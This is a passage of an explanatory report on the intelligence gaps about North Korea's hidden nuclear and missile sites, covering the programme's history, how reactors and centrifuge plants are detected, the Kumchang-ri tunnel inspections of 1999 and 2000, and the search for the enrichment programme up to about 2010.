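# Intelligence gaps on hidden North Korean nuclear and missile sites

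## North Korea's weapons programme and what a strike planner must know

North Korea makes its own nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, and outsiders have never had a complete list of the sites where it does so. International inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009. Foreign governments and private researchers have pieced together what they know from satellite images, intercepted messages, trade records, defectors, and photographs the state chose to publish. The evidence is enough to establish a good deal about the programme, but it may be too little to plan a strike, because planners can target only the sites that have been found.

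### The programme from the 1950s to 2026

North Korea's nuclear programme developed around Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of the capital, Pyongyang. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2007), a report for the US Congress, traces the programme to cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. A first research reactor started up in 1967. A small reactor built with North Korean expertise and foreign parts followed in 1986. It was rated at 5 megawatts of electricity and could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Later that year, American satellites detected high-explosives testing and a new plant for separating plutonium.

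North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, began safeguards inspections there only in 1992. By April 1993 the IAEA's board had concluded that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for aid. Western intelligence agencies thought at the time that it had already separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, while other estimates ran to four or five.

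The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 American negotiators confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret uranium programme, the deal collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its plants. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, with a yield below one kiloton. Another round of diplomacy brought inspectors back to Yongbyon in July 2007. They left in April 2009, and the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) states that the agency has been unable to carry out any safeguards measures in the country since. North Korea conducted further nuclear tests in 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017.

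As of January 2026, North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads and held enough material for at least 90, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites a March 2026 figure of about 60 from the Federation of American Scientists. The two estimates are hardly independent, since the SIPRI tables summarise work that Kristensen and Korda publish with the Federation. Euronews (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, gave a looser estimate of "a few dozen warheads" and said that increases in production were hard to calculate without a visit.

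These totals rest partly on estimates of how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country has produced. An undiscovered enrichment plant would therefore make the warhead count too low, as well as being missing from the map. Outsiders believe the North enriches uranium at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), and the Yongbyon plant gained another extension as recently as October.

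### Why a reactor is easier to find than a centrifuge hall

There are two ways to make the explosive core of a bomb, and they differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. In the plutonium route, a reactor irradiates uranium fuel until some of it turns into plutonium. After the spent fuel has cooled for months, workers strip off its metal cladding, dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and extract the plutonium with solvents. Uranium enrichment needs no reactor. Gas centrifuges, tall cylinders spinning at very high speed, separate the lighter, rarer isotope uranium-235 from uranium-238. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together in a cascade. Material with at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapon designs usually use about 90%.

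A running reactor has to release heat. In MIT News' *Explained*, a 2018 account of the search for secret plants, the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp says infrared satellites can see this heat leaving a building or entering a river. He also lists radioactive gases, such as xenon and krypton-85, that escape from the reactor or from the chemical processing of its fuel. The IAEA, with no inspectors on the ground, used signs of heat to follow a new reactor at Yongbyon. It saw a strong flow of cooling water from October 2023, then steam and melting river ice during a cold spell that December, which meant the water was warm and the reactor had started. Over the same year, the agency also counted eleven short shutdowns at the older 5-megawatt reactor and one of up to 26 days.

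Even at a known site, it can be hard to tell whether North Korea is separating plutonium. In early 2003 satellites spotted trucks at Yongbyon and then activity at the separation plant, but analysts could not tell from the images whether spent fuel had been moved or large-scale separation was under way. American attempts to detect krypton-85, a gas released during separation, suggested that some separation had taken place but were, in Nikitin's summary, largely inconclusive. A small plant at an unknown location would be even harder to detect. The krypton already in the atmosphere quickly masks such a plant's limited releases, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* explains, and detecting them with fixed stations would take a dense network. A determined government could also freeze the krypton out of the plant's exhaust.

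A centrifuge plant gives off far fewer signs that an observer can detect. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts the power use of a typical plant at about 160 watts per square metre, which is comparable to an average food-service building and too low for infrared imaging to pick out. Gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, needed about sixty times as much. Centrifuges also fit inside buildings that look like any other factory. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so leaks tend to draw air in and release very little uranium gas.

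*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) models a plant with about 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design, the P-2, producing 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year. The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon is also 25 kilograms. The plant would cover about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court, and draw about 200 kilowatts. This is a denser load than the figure from Wood and colleagues, but only a twenty-fifth of the electrical rating of the small Yongbyon reactor, which also gives off more energy as heat than it delivers as electricity.

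Habib mainly studied whether the magnetic field of centrifuge motors could reveal an enrichment plant. A detector could pick up 1,000 centrifuges with unshielded motors from one or two kilometres away. A centimetre of aluminium around each motor cuts that range to between 70 and 150 metres, and five centimetres cuts it to less than ten metres. Chemical traces can be detected from somewhat farther away, but, according to Wood and colleagues, not beyond a few kilometres. All of these techniques therefore work only if the detector is already near the right building.

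Reactors and centrifuges are harder to see when they are in a tunnel or buried hall. Analysts have no roofline to measure and cannot see the floor plan or equipment from above. A buried reactor would still have to get rid of its heat, so it would be harder to hide than centrifuges, which give off little. On the surface, analysts can see mostly entrances, roads and support buildings.

North Korea has many of these entrances. *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022) surveys what open-source analysts (researchers outside government who use commercial satellite images, state media and public records) have confirmed, and counts more than 2,500 underground sites. Most are hardened artillery positions, factories, stores, air bases or parts of missile bases. Other estimates go as high as 14,000, with civilian works included. In its 2021 report *North Korea Military Power*, the Pentagon's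 Defense Intelligence Agency called the North's complex of hardened sites "the largest and most fortified" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine).

### Four questions about a hidden programme

Someone planning a strike needs answers to four questions, which public argument tends to run together:

1. Does the programme exist?
2. Where is it?
3. What does this particular building do?
4. Is the list of sites complete?

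Intelligence agencies can learn that a weapons programme exists years before they learn where it is. In August 2007 the US intelligence agencies reported high confidence that North Korea had pursued a uranium enrichment capability, and at least moderate confidence that the effort continued. Yet American officials said they did not know where the programme was based, so strike planners had no site to target. A year later, Wood and colleagues mentioned reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but wrote that no evidence of a plant had emerged. The first confirmed location came in 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment hall at Yongbyon.

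Analysts can know where a building is without knowing what it is for. Between 2009 and 2019, the IAEA watched new buildings go up in one corner of the fuel fabrication plant at Yongbyon. In 2024, it said their location and layout suggested a link to making fuel, but it still could not determine their purpose.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish, because finding another plant shows only that the old list was incomplete, and others may still be missing. A search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as its chance of detecting a site, and that chance is small for a modest centrifuge hall in a tunnel.

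How much these intelligence gaps matter depends on what the attacker wants to achieve. A delaying strike aims to set a programme back and accepts that some of it will survive, so a partial list of targets may be enough if the sites on it are real and important. A disarming strike aims to destroy every weapon, or every means of making one, so the list must be complete and the attacker must know that it is.

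### How outsiders collect information

Five methods supply most of the evidence, and each is more useful for some of the four questions than for others. Satellites photograph construction, vehicles and heat where analysts have thought to look. Intercepted communications can reveal orders, names and activity if the people involved use channels that outsiders can tap. Informants, including defectors, can describe the inside of a building or point to one nobody had noticed, but their accounts are hard to check. Procurement tracking follows purchases of specialised goods abroad, such as the metals and motors that centrifuges need. Inspection puts trained people inside the building with instruments.

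Nikitin observes that intelligence agencies can detect imports for enrichment more easily than activity inside North Korea. Purchases are therefore good evidence that a programme exists but poor evidence of where the goods ended up. Habib points out that satellite images are of little use in finding a secret centrifuge plant until an analyst learns its rough location from other information, and gives the example of Iran's plant at Natanz, whose location an opposition group had to reveal. Only inspection can directly establish what a facility is for, and outsiders lost that access in 2009. The IAEA states that without access it cannot confirm whether a facility is operating, how it is laid out, or what the activity there is for.

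### Confidence levels, missed sites and false alarms

Intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to their judgments to show how well their sources support them. American agencies use three levels: high, moderate and low. Confidence is different from probability. An analyst may think a tunnel likely holds centrifuges but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one defector's story. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, found that the governing directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, and that agencies disagreed about the criteria. A reader should also check which claim the confidence applies to. The high confidence of 2007 applied to the pursuit of a capability, not to the location of any building.

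A target list can omit a real weapons site (a missed site) or include a suspected site where there is no weapons work (a false alarm). American inspectors concluded that the tunnels at Kumchang-ri were a false alarm. Some early reports also took Kyongje-dong for a ballistic missile base. Analysts at CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found two large concrete pads in front of the tunnel entrances there, but none of the big barracks, vehicle storage or drive-through buildings for missile trucks that such a base needs. They judged that it was most likely a shelter for helicopters.

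Reducing the number of missed sites tends to increase the number of false targets, and vice versa. If an analyst tries to miss nothing by listing every tunnel that looks at all suspicious, and wrongly flags just one in a hundred of the 2,500 known underground sites, the list gains 25 false targets. Each takes weapons to hit and may have people inside. A stricter standard shortens the list but leaves off more real sites. The attacker would discover a missed site only after the bombing, if at all, and North Korea would still have whatever was in it.

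### What a negotiator can do without coordinates

Strike planners need a site's coordinates, but diplomats can begin with much less information because they can ask the other side to declare what it has. In October 2007, when Washington still did not know where North Korea's uranium programme was, North Korea agreed with the United States and four other governments to declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. Inspectors can check such a declaration against other evidence, and any omission they find counts against the government that made it.

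American officials had reasoned similarly sixteen years earlier. *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat* (Wampler, 2019) includes a declassified strategy paper from December 1991 in which officials acknowledged gaps in intelligence about the processing of nuclear material at Yongbyon and noted signs that the North might move and hide its processing facilities before letting anyone in. They planned to press for talks and inspections anyway. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, told the South Koreans and Japanese that the United States should not consider military measures, because discussing them could endanger the diplomacy.

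Talks postpone the question of whether North Korea has declared everything, but they don't settle it. A follow-up paper in 1992 identified the completeness of the North's declarations as the next test once inspections were agreed, and raised the concern that it might first produce and hide "significant amounts of plutonium". Inspectors gained access to Yongbyon that year and had a declaration to check, but the IAEA has never been able to verify that the declaration was correct and complete.

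## The Kumchang-ri tunnels and the inspections of 1999 and 2000

In 1998 American officials knew of a suspicious set of tunnels near Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri), a village about 40 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon, but did not know what was inside them. Some intelligence agencies thought North Korea meant to put a plutonium reactor there, which would have broken the 1994 Agreed Framework. The Clinton administration negotiated for months to gain access, and American teams inspected the tunnels in May 1999 and May 2000. Analysts could then check what they had inferred from satellite images against the teams' findings, which is rarely possible for North Korea.

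### What the satellites showed

Suspicion began with satellite photographs from 1989 that showed pipelines and tunnels under construction, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's site profile, *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. It grew when analysts worked out that the military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was also working here. The heaps of excavated soil implied a cavity large enough for a reactor or a reprocessing (plutonium-separation) plant, and nearby dams and a pipeline looked like parts of a cooling system. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the volume at 400,000 cubic metres, equal to a cube about 74 metres on each side, and says it could hold a 200-megawatt graphite-moderated reactor, the same type as the one at Yongbyon but much larger.

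The inference was reasonable, but each clue was weak. Analysts could use the soil to estimate how much rock had been removed, but not to determine what the site would hold. Many underground factories need water and power, and an army crew that has built one large project is likely to be given the next one, whatever its purpose. An unfinished reactor would not have given off heat or krypton that could confirm what it was. Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition lawmaker in South Korea, said in October 1998 that the elite engineers, the electric wiring and the dam proved the site was nuclear, but an underground arms factory could have had all three.

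### The leak of August 1998

The public learned of the site on 17 August 1998, when the New York Times quoted unnamed American officials. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* summarises the story. Spy satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside. "Other intelligence", which the officials would not describe, had led the administration to believe that North Korea intended to build a reactor and a reprocessing centre inside. Estimates of how long this would take ranged from two to six years. A senior official said the North had not yet broken the Agreed Framework, because there was no evidence that it had begun pouring cement for either plant. The leader of the later inspection team recalled in a piece for WUWF (2019) that satellite images had shown workers pouring concrete. Both accounts can be right if the concrete was for the tunnels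 or the dams.

The story also placed the site at the wrong mountain, 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon. FAS's *Myohyang Mountains* at first gave the same location, then added a correction pointing to Kumchang-ri. The coordinates on that page for the two places are about 100 kilometres apart. The intelligence agencies presumably had the right location, since the photographs were theirs, but anyone relying on the newspapers had the wrong one.

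Opinions within the government differed. "For all we know it could be a big underground parking garage," a senior defence official said, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 August, 1998*. FAS reported that nonproliferation officials in three agencies that track secret foreign programmes had heard nothing about the site. One of them noted that North Korea was digging thousands of tunnels at any one time. Joel Wit, then at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, questioned the motive, since the North could break the agreement by restarting the plants it already had, which it did four years later.

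By November some officials sounded much more certain. Charles Kartman, the American envoy, said that Washington and Seoul both saw "compelling evidence" that North Korea intended to use the site for nuclear-related activities. President Clinton spoke of "a strong suspicion", while South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, said that nobody had found conclusive evidence. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 23 November, 1998* carries all three remarks, made within days of one another. Kartman's claim was about North Korea's intentions, and photographs of an excavation are poor evidence of those.

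### The price of access

North Korea first said the tunnels were for storing food and later that they served national security. It asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. The Independent's *Koreans refuse access to `reactor'* reported that the money would be due if American suspicions proved unfounded. A government with a half-built reactor in the mountain would have gained little from those terms. The offer was therefore evidence of innocence, though weak, since the North may have expected Washington to refuse.

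Washington refused, but it still needed an answer. North Korea had fired a long-range missile over Japan on 31 August, and Congress was threatening to stop paying for the fuel oil the United States owed under the Agreed Framework. In September Kartman had told the U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, in *Recent Developments in North Korea* (1998), that any clarification must include access to the site and that "verbal assurances will not suffice".

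The United States and North Korea announced a deal on 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks. The Acronym Institute's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) reproduces the terms. An American team would visit in May with access to the entire site, and there would be further visits for as long as American concerns remained. In return, the United States promised a pilot project to improve potato growing. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said the United States had not agreed to any "compensation".

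The United States still provided food aid. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* cites press reports of a confidential document that promised 500,000 tons in exchange for the inspections. Washington pledged 100,000 tons on 22 March, six days after the deal. It pledged another 400,000 tons on 17 May, the day before the inspection team's trip began, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. The two pledges add up to the reported figure and brought the American total for the year to 600,000 tons. NTI values that amount of food at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded.

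The administration insisted that the aid was humanitarian. North Korea was in a famine, and the United States had given 500,000 tons in 1998 without inspecting anything, so it would probably have sent most of the food anyway. But the timing makes it hard to believe the two were entirely separate. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Republican critics called the deal a "reward for bad behavior".

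### Three days at the site

The State Department published its findings on 25 June 1999, and the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints most of them. A team of fourteen, including technical experts, was in North Korea from 18 to 24 May and at Kumchang-ri from 20 to 22 May. After a local official led an orientation tour, the team spent two days underground. It crossed the complex several times at its own pace, following a plan it drew up in consultation with the North Koreans, and measured and videotaped all the underground areas of the main complex. On the surface, it visited unfinished dams, an electric substation, and utility and construction buildings, and photographed the facilities the two sides had agreed on.

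The team saw no sign that North Korea was concealing any part of the complex. Excavation was almost complete, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and nothing indicated that anyone had ever installed equipment there.

FAS's page on Kumchangni reports the conclusions reached after the technical review. The site contained no plutonium production reactor or reprocessing plant, either completed or under construction. Its size and layout at the time made it unsuitable for such a reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one, and it was "not well designed" for reprocessing. However, the space was large enough that it could support such a facility in the future if substantially modified. The State Department therefore said that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework "at present".

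The tunnels' layout is stronger evidence than their emptiness, because workers can remove equipment before a visit but cannot easily disguise the shape of a chamber cut from rock. A reactor also needs a single hall that is high and wide enough, which narrow tunnels cannot provide, however many there are. Analysts had judged the space by the excavated soil, which could not show how the space was arranged.

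A second team began its visit on 23 May 2000 and left North Korea on 27 May. The *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) says the North gave "unhampered access" and that the team found conditions unchanged in the year since the first visit. The site was still unfinished and the tunnels still empty.

### Why the tunnels might have been empty

Some critics suspected that North Korea had removed the evidence. When the deal was announced, Henry Sokolski, who ran a nonproliferation group in Washington, objected that the North had had almost a year to "clean out" the site (CBS News, 1999). Other sceptics said that satellites had shown more vehicles and people there before the inspection.

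In the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) of 28 May, spokesman James Rubin answered that the site had not reached the stage at which anyone would install such equipment, and that the United States had other ways of watching it. The bare rock supports his account, because heavy machinery needs foundations, anchor points, ducts and cable runs, and stripping all of these out would probably leave marks. Extra traffic before a visit by foreigners would also be expected at an innocent site.

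Laboratory tests of samples could have revealed traces of past work with uranium or plutonium, though not a reactor that North Korea had planned but never fuelled. Sampling is not on the State Department's list of agreed activities, and Rubin declined to answer when a reporter asked whether the team had brought back any material.

It is harder to rule out that North Korea had nuclear plans for the tunnels and dropped them after the leak. The unsuitable layout is much weaker evidence against centrifuges than against a reactor, because centrifuges fit into spaces that no reactor could use, and the published conclusions do not mention enrichment. The lack of progress by May 2000 fits an ordinary military project as well as an abandoned nuclear one, because a secret bunker loses much of its value once the Americans have the right to tour it every year. Engineering drawings, testimony from the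 site's engineers or orders for equipment bound for Kumchang-ri could show which explanation is right, but none of that evidence is public.

Only one informant's account is on record, and it helps little. NTI cites a North Korean army major who said the tunnels vented exhaust from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. The claim comes from a Korean translation of a Chinese debriefing. It would require a very long duct, and neither inspection team reported one.

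Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, argued before the visits that the site might well be ordinary. *North Korea's Underground Construction* (Quinones 1998) draws on his thirteen trips to the country. He wrote that North Korea had put many factories and most military installations underground because its army remembered American bombing in the Korean War. He had heard blasting inside a mountain near Yongbyon and concluded that soldiers were building shelters for air defences. At a mountain resort, he had watched thousands of workers tunnel into granite to make an exhibition hall for gifts to Kim Jong-il.

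Quinones also described driving and flying near the reported site and seeing nothing unusual. But he was relying on the location in the newspapers, which was wrong, so his observations are not evidence about Kumchang-ri. He had found a gold mine around Unsan, 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon. The error does not undermine his general point that, in a country with so many tunnels, analysts should believe in a reactor only if it is by far the most likely explanation of the particular clues.

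Quinones blamed the scare on leaks by "pessimists" in the intelligence agencies who wanted a tougher policy. This is plausible because the scare came during a fight over funding for the Agreed Framework. One senior nonproliferation official also wondered whether somebody in Washington was "spin-doctoring". But Quinones did not identify a leaker, and a leaker's motive would not show that the underlying analysis was dishonest. One official who had advised Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, to treat the site as a serious issue later called that "the biggest mistake I made in my career as a civil servant". His remark, from an article reposted by Cambodian News Update (2013), seems to describe an honest error.

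The suspicion that the tunnels housed a reactor or reprocessing plant was most likely a false alarm, but their purpose is still unknown. Rubin said in May that experts were trying to determine what the site was for, but the June conclusions did not include an answer.

### What an inspection can prove

Inspectors can establish what is in a building on the day they visit and take measurements to judge whether it would suit a particular use. Rubin claimed that the prospect of repeat visits would also deter North Korea from misusing the site later. How far inspections achieve either aim depends on what the host allows. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA inspectors see an explosives test site beside Yongbyon but refused to let them take environmental samples. It said the explosions were for shaping metal, and the agency could not prove otherwise.

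Even a perfect inspection of Kumchang-ri would have settled the question for only one site. Sokolski noted that the Defense Department reportedly wanted to inspect 12 others. Nine months passed between the leak and the first visit, so at that pace, inspecting the 12 one after another would have taken nine years. North Korea could have moved a small programme many times in that period.

### The explosives test site a kilometre away

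Researchers again named Kumchang-ri as a suspected weapons site in 2026. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026), a report for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, lists it as one of two places where North Korea has probably tested the conventional explosives that compress a nuclear bomb's core. Engineers can run such tests with natural or depleted uranium instead of weapons-grade material.

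Officials from North Asia had told the institute that there was a test site at Kumchang-ni, but not exactly where. The institute searched satellite images of the area around the tunnels and found a bunker beside a cleared pad in an isolated valley. Albright and Faragasso put the bunker one kilometre from the tunnels and warn readers not to confuse the two. Their coordinates for the bunker are about 1.3 kilometres from those on the FAS page for the tunnels, which confirms that the sites are separate.

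That this was an explosives testing site is an inference. A group called Strategic Sentinel had earlier labelled it a missile launch site, but the apparent blast craters there, 5 to 7.8 metres wide, fit explosives testing better. The site appears in images from 2010 and may be older, so it could have existed when the American teams visited. Their access covered the tunnels and agreed supporting facilities, so North Korea did not have to show them a bunker in another valley.

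Explosives testing on a nearby pad is not evidence of an underground reactor, so the report does not change the conclusion about the tunnels. It does make it more plausible that North Korea later used the empty tunnels for weapons-related work, since the inspectors' findings hold only up to May 2000. The shared name could also cause a targeting error, because a target list entry for "Kumchang-ni" could lead to the tunnels being bombed when the planner meant the test pad. The pad may no longer matter much, because part of the bunker's roof came off in early 2025 and Albright and Faragasso think the site may be out of use.

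### What a strike in late 1998 would have hit

If Clinton had ordered an attack on the tunnels that autumn, the bombs would have hit bare rock, unfinished dams, a substation and anyone working there. Press reports put the workforce at about 15,000. The attack would not have destroyed any reactor, reprocessing plant or plutonium.

The known plutonium was in Yongbyon, most of it in about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The reactor there was frozen, IAEA inspectors were present, and a joint project to seal the rods in canisters was nearly complete. An attack meant to keep North Korea from obtaining plutonium would have given it a reason to expel the inspectors and reprocess the rods. An attack also risked a wider war. Kartman told the senators that Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery and Scud missiles and that "estimates of casualties are enormous".

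If the tunnels had been bombed, the attackers might never have learned that there was no reactor inside. A collapsed tunnel looks much the same from above whether or not it held a reactor, and a government that had risked war to destroy one would have been tempted to announce that it had succeeded. In Iraq after 2003, by contrast, the invaders could search the country and learn that the weapons they had expected were not there.

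There was also no need to hurry, because the agencies estimated that North Korea was at least two years from finishing whatever it was building. Waiting nine months for an inspection would have carried little risk even if the suspicion had been right. Delay would have been riskier with a plant that was already running. North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment in those years, and destroying the tunnels at Kumchang-ri would not have affected that work.

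## Procurement records, informants and the search for enrichment, 1998 to 2010

American analysts had located a suspect site at Kumchang-ri but probably guessed wrong about what was in it. With uranium enrichment, by contrast, they gathered good evidence from the late 1990s that North Korea was buying parts for a centrifuge plant, but for more than a decade nobody outside the country could say publicly where the parts had gone.

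### What a purchase reveals

Gas centrifuges need parts that few countries can make. The rotor must be strong enough not to break at high speed, it turns on special bearings and magnets in a vacuum, and its motor runs on current from a frequency converter. A government that cannot make these parts has to buy them abroad, where a manufacturer, a broker or a customs officer may tell an intelligence agency about the order. If analysts can count a critical part, they have a rough upper limit on the number of machines.

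Procurement records normally trace goods only as far as the buyer. One North Korean buyer was the Nam Chongang Trading Company, which Hecker (2010), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as an arm of the country's atomic energy bureau. An invoice with that name on it suggests that the goods were for the nuclear programme, but does not show where they went next.

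Pakistan was the most important supplier. Heinonen (2020), in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, traces the link to 1993, when Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited North Korea to acquire missile technology. Some time after 1997, Pakistan provided about two dozen P-1 and more productive P-2 centrifuges, along with a small amount of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Some accounts date the delivery to 2000 and others to 2002. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's former president, wrote in his memoirs that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the country's centrifuge laboratory, had sent 20 P-1s and four P-2s. Khan's laboratory also trained North Korean specialists.

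Those 24 centrifuges could not have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in any useful time. At the output per machine that North Korean engineers later claimed for their own plant, they would have needed about fifty years to produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and most of them were of the weaker type. They were valuable as models to copy. The transfer was therefore strong evidence that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium, but it did little to show that the country could already do so on a useful scale.

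Informants added little. Donald Gregg, once the CIA's station chief in Seoul, called North Korea the "longest running intelligence failure" in the history of American espionage. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, an account of the early years, the retired CIA analyst Froscher (2019) writes that Gregg meant the failure to recruit human sources. The few people who did talk were hard to rely on. In January 2004 a Yongbyon official told one of Hecker's colleagues that the country had run a centrifuge programme in the 1980s and given it up in the early 1990s, but the North Koreans later retracted this.

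Khan said that North Korea might have had "maybe 3,000 or even more" centrifuges by 2002, according to a Washington Post story that the Washington Institute recounted in 2010. As a supplier he had reason to know, but his wording shows that the figure was a guess. Pakistan had also put him under house arrest in 2004, and his account, in which the Pakistani state had helped the North, served his own defence.

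### The CIA's estimate of November 2002

North Korea's early attempts to buy enrichment equipment looked like research. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official at the end of the Clinton administration, remembered "sketchy" information about attempts to buy equipment that an enrichment programme could use, according to Arms Control Today's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program*. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* reports that North Korea tried to buy two frequency converters from a Japanese manufacturer in 1999. That year the US Department of Energy reported that the North was in the early stages of an enrichment effort with Pakistan. As late as June 2002, a US national intelligence estimate contained only a few comments on enrichment and described at least a research project.

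The following month Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, told senators that "very good intelligence" had raised the number of centrifuges North Korea might be acquiring by an order of magnitude. Lewis reproduces the testimony in *North Korea*, a post on his blog Arms Control Wonk, and adds a Washington Post report that the new intelligence concerned large amounts of high-strength aluminium. By September the agencies had concluded that the North had moved from research to production.

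The CIA sent Congress a short unclassified version on 19 November 2002. The agency assessed that North Korea had begun its centrifuge programme about two years earlier. In 2001 the North had started seeking centrifuge-related materials "in large quantities". It had also obtained equipment suitable for feed and withdrawal systems, which put uranium gas into the cascades and collect what comes out. The CIA wrote that it had recently learned of a plant under construction, but did not give its location. According to the agency, the plant could make enough weapons-grade uranium for "two or more nuclear weapons per year" and could be fully operational as soon as mid-decade.

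The claims that North Korea was shopping for enrichment equipment were better supported than the claim about a plant. Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, drew on interviews with American, South Korean, Chinese and Japanese officials and concluded that the most important evidence for the plant was North Korea's orders for thousands of aluminium tubes from Germany and Russia. The tubes could have been for storage or resale. Feed and withdrawal equipment is stronger evidence of a plant, but it can also be stored unused. It is still not public whether the CIA had separate evidence of construction.

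The mid-decade date was also a best case for North Korea. Heinonen gives the usual timetable for a new centrifuge: a year testing single machines, a year on small cascades, a year on full-size ones, then two years building a plant of 1,000 to 2,000 machines. He estimates that North Korea, starting from the Pakistani kit, could have finished such a plant in 2005 at the earliest, provided nothing went badly wrong. Based on the output figures North Korea later gave, enriching enough uranium for two weapons a year would take about 2,500 P-2-type machines. According to Albright, officials nonetheless told reporters in late 2002 that the plant might be finished by the end of 2003 and make enough enriched uranium for up to six weapons a year.

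Official accounts disagreed on when the programme had grown large. James Kelly, assistant secretary of state for East Asia at the time, said in 2006 that the North had possessed "way over a thousand" centrifuges since about 1998. The CIA thought the programme had begun two years after that. Kelly called the intelligence "conclusive" and "retroactive in nature", so the agencies may have learned more after the November paper, but if so, they have not published it.

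### The disputed admission

Kelly had taken the findings to Pyongyang on 3 October 2002. Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, reconstructs the meetings from both sides' accounts. Kelly was instructed to say that relations could not improve until North Korea dismantled its enrichment programme. By his own account, he presented no specific evidence. Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan called the charge a fabrication. Senior North Korean officials conferred through the night, and a more senior diplomat, Kang Sok Ju, gave their answer the next day.

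Kelly reported that Kang had made it "quite clear" that the North was proceeding with a programme to make highly enriched uranium. North Korean officials said Kang had claimed only a right to nuclear weapons. Their foreign ministry said on 25 October that the country was entitled to possess nuclear weapons and "any type of weapon more powerful than that". Hecker later told senators that the North Koreans had a Korean-language transcript that they said contained no specific admission. They had also explained that the more powerful weapon was the unity of their people.

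There are reasons to doubt each version. A former senior American official told the analyst Joel Wit that the admission was less clear in the transcript than in later retellings, and Lewis thinks Kelly may have heard what he expected to hear. But the October statement did not explicitly dispute the charge, and the officials who spoke to the journalist Don Oberdorfer in November never denied seeking to enrich uranium. The statement also offered to settle the matter in return for a nonaggression treaty. Kang was probably deliberately ambiguous, hoping to bargain with a programme he had neither confirmed nor denied.

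The dispute hardly matters to the search for the plant, because even on Kelly's reading, Kang confirmed only that a programme existed. Albright notes that nobody has reported Kang saying that North Korea was building a large plant, let alone where it was.

After the United States confronted North Korea over a uranium plant it could not publicly locate, the consortium supplying the North with fuel oil announced a halt on 14 November, and on 12 December the North said it would restart Yongbyon. Inspectors could no longer monitor plutonium whose location they knew. By the end of June 2003, according to Froscher, the North had reprocessed the stored fuel rods and recovered enough plutonium for four or five weapons. Froscher argues that the Agreed Framework was already in trouble. In *What I Found in North Korea* (2010), Hecker blames the Bush administration rather than the intelligence, saying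 the administration ended the deal without preparing for the consequences.

### Three suspected addresses

Press reports soon named possible sites for the missing enrichment plant. Those collected in Lewis's *Hagap (하갑) UGF* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) mentioned a tunnel complex near Yeongjeo-ri, the Academy of Sciences in Pyongyang and a large underground facility near Hagap. As best Lewis can tell, American agencies suspected Hagap because the engineering unit that had worked at Yongbyon and Kumchang-ri had also built the facility there. A defector who placed centrifuge work near Huichon, less than 20 kilometres upriver, may have meant Hagap.

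Others thought Hagap was an archive. A defence official told a trade publication that American analysts did not believe the complex was part of the enrichment effort, and that surveillance had detected historical or archival articles going in. Daniel Pinkston, a specialist on the North Korean military, had also heard that it held the ruling party's archives. None of the three sites was confirmed as an enrichment plant.

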